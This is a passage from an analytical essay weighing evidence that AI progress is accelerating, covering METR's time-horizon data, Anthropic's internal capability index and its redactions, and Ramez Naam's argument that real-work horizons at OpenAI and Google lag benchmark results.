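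Some evidence suggests that the form of a test influences results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar task structure or score format ranked the models more alike than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same capability. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same one. This could mean that the tests share a bias, or that models have one broad ability that affects their scores on all of them. Desai and colleagues compared rankings, not growth over time, so their results make the objection plausible but don't confirm it.

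A change of benchmarks cannot explain an acceleration in METR's data, because version 1.1 of its suite puts old and new models on the same scale with the same tasks. METR's series is also nearly identical to Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, so the acceleration is unlikely to come from converting difficulty into human time. The distances still depend on the assumed S-shape, but Epoch AI used the same kind of S-shaped model for WeirdML and found no acceleration, so the method does not produce one automatically.

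The WeirdML result has two possible explanations. The acceleration elsewhere may be real but narrow, since WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not emphasised these conditions. Or the index may have too little data from before reasoning models, only about a year, to reveal a change. More benchmarks outside mathematics and programming would help to decide between these explanations, provided their data go back far enough.

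### Anthropic's internal index

METR made a stronger claim of acceleration on 5 November 2026, after an investigation of about eleven weeks inside Anthropic. It used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, overall, METR judged the speed-up on well-specified tasks to be a factor of about two compared with March 2024 to October 2025, and thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible.

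Drift alone could produce a ratio of 1.9 only if it were absent before October 2025 and then added 90% of the earlier growth rate each year. That would be a very large change, but a smaller one could still account for part of the increase. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also thought that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio even if recent scores were accurate. But it also noted that the estimate could prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

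Public data are less clear. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, on the existing trend of the public ECI. Anthropic's version showed a larger jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, explains that the two are not directly comparable because Anthropic combines public benchmarks with internal ones. Outsiders cannot check whether the internal tests have changed over time or whether developers trained models to do well on them.

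The best reply is that the public ECI leaves out the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that anyone who looks only at released models can see one step at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he argues that this reading is untenable once the internal models are included. An earlier Anthropic estimate put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it covers newer, unreleased models. METR had access to those models' scores, so its figure is better evidence than a company's own announcement. But the data come from a single company, and the figure depends heavily on a few recent models.

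Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This may be a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders must then rely on METR's judgement. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged this, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data.

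The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research and was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. If so, part of the company's acceleration would not appear in the frontier across all companies.

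### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks of every kind overstate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI models. From these, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours. Extrapolations from the ECI to METR's scale give newer models horizons 33 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google.

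Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the models' tools, so these problems do not explain the gap.

Part of the difference arises because METR times people with general skills. Naam acknowledges that a specialist who already knows the work might finish up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave gaps of factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, or roughly two doublings. The rest could come from the messiness of real work, which METR's well-defined, automatically scored tasks mostly exclude.

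A constant gap of any size would not affect the growth rate. If the real-work horizon were always 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, it would double just as often. The more serious part of Naam's argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. One would expect this if developers were improving their models mainly on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

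The evidence for a widening gap is still limited. Four months covers only about one doubling at the benchmark's recent pace, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November publications. The tasks may also have become harder, because people tend to give better models harder work, even among tasks of the same length. The success rate can then stay flat while the model improves. But companies have strong reasons to train models for their own researchers' work, so continued slow growth there would be hard to dismiss.

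METR and Naam could both be right, since METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and Naam's concerns everyday research. A forecaster has to decide which of these to predict before choosing indicators. OpenAI could test the claim that the gap is widening by running one of its June models on a sample of the October tasks. If the old model did much worse on them than on the June tasks, that would mean the work had become harder and the models had improved despite the flat success rate.
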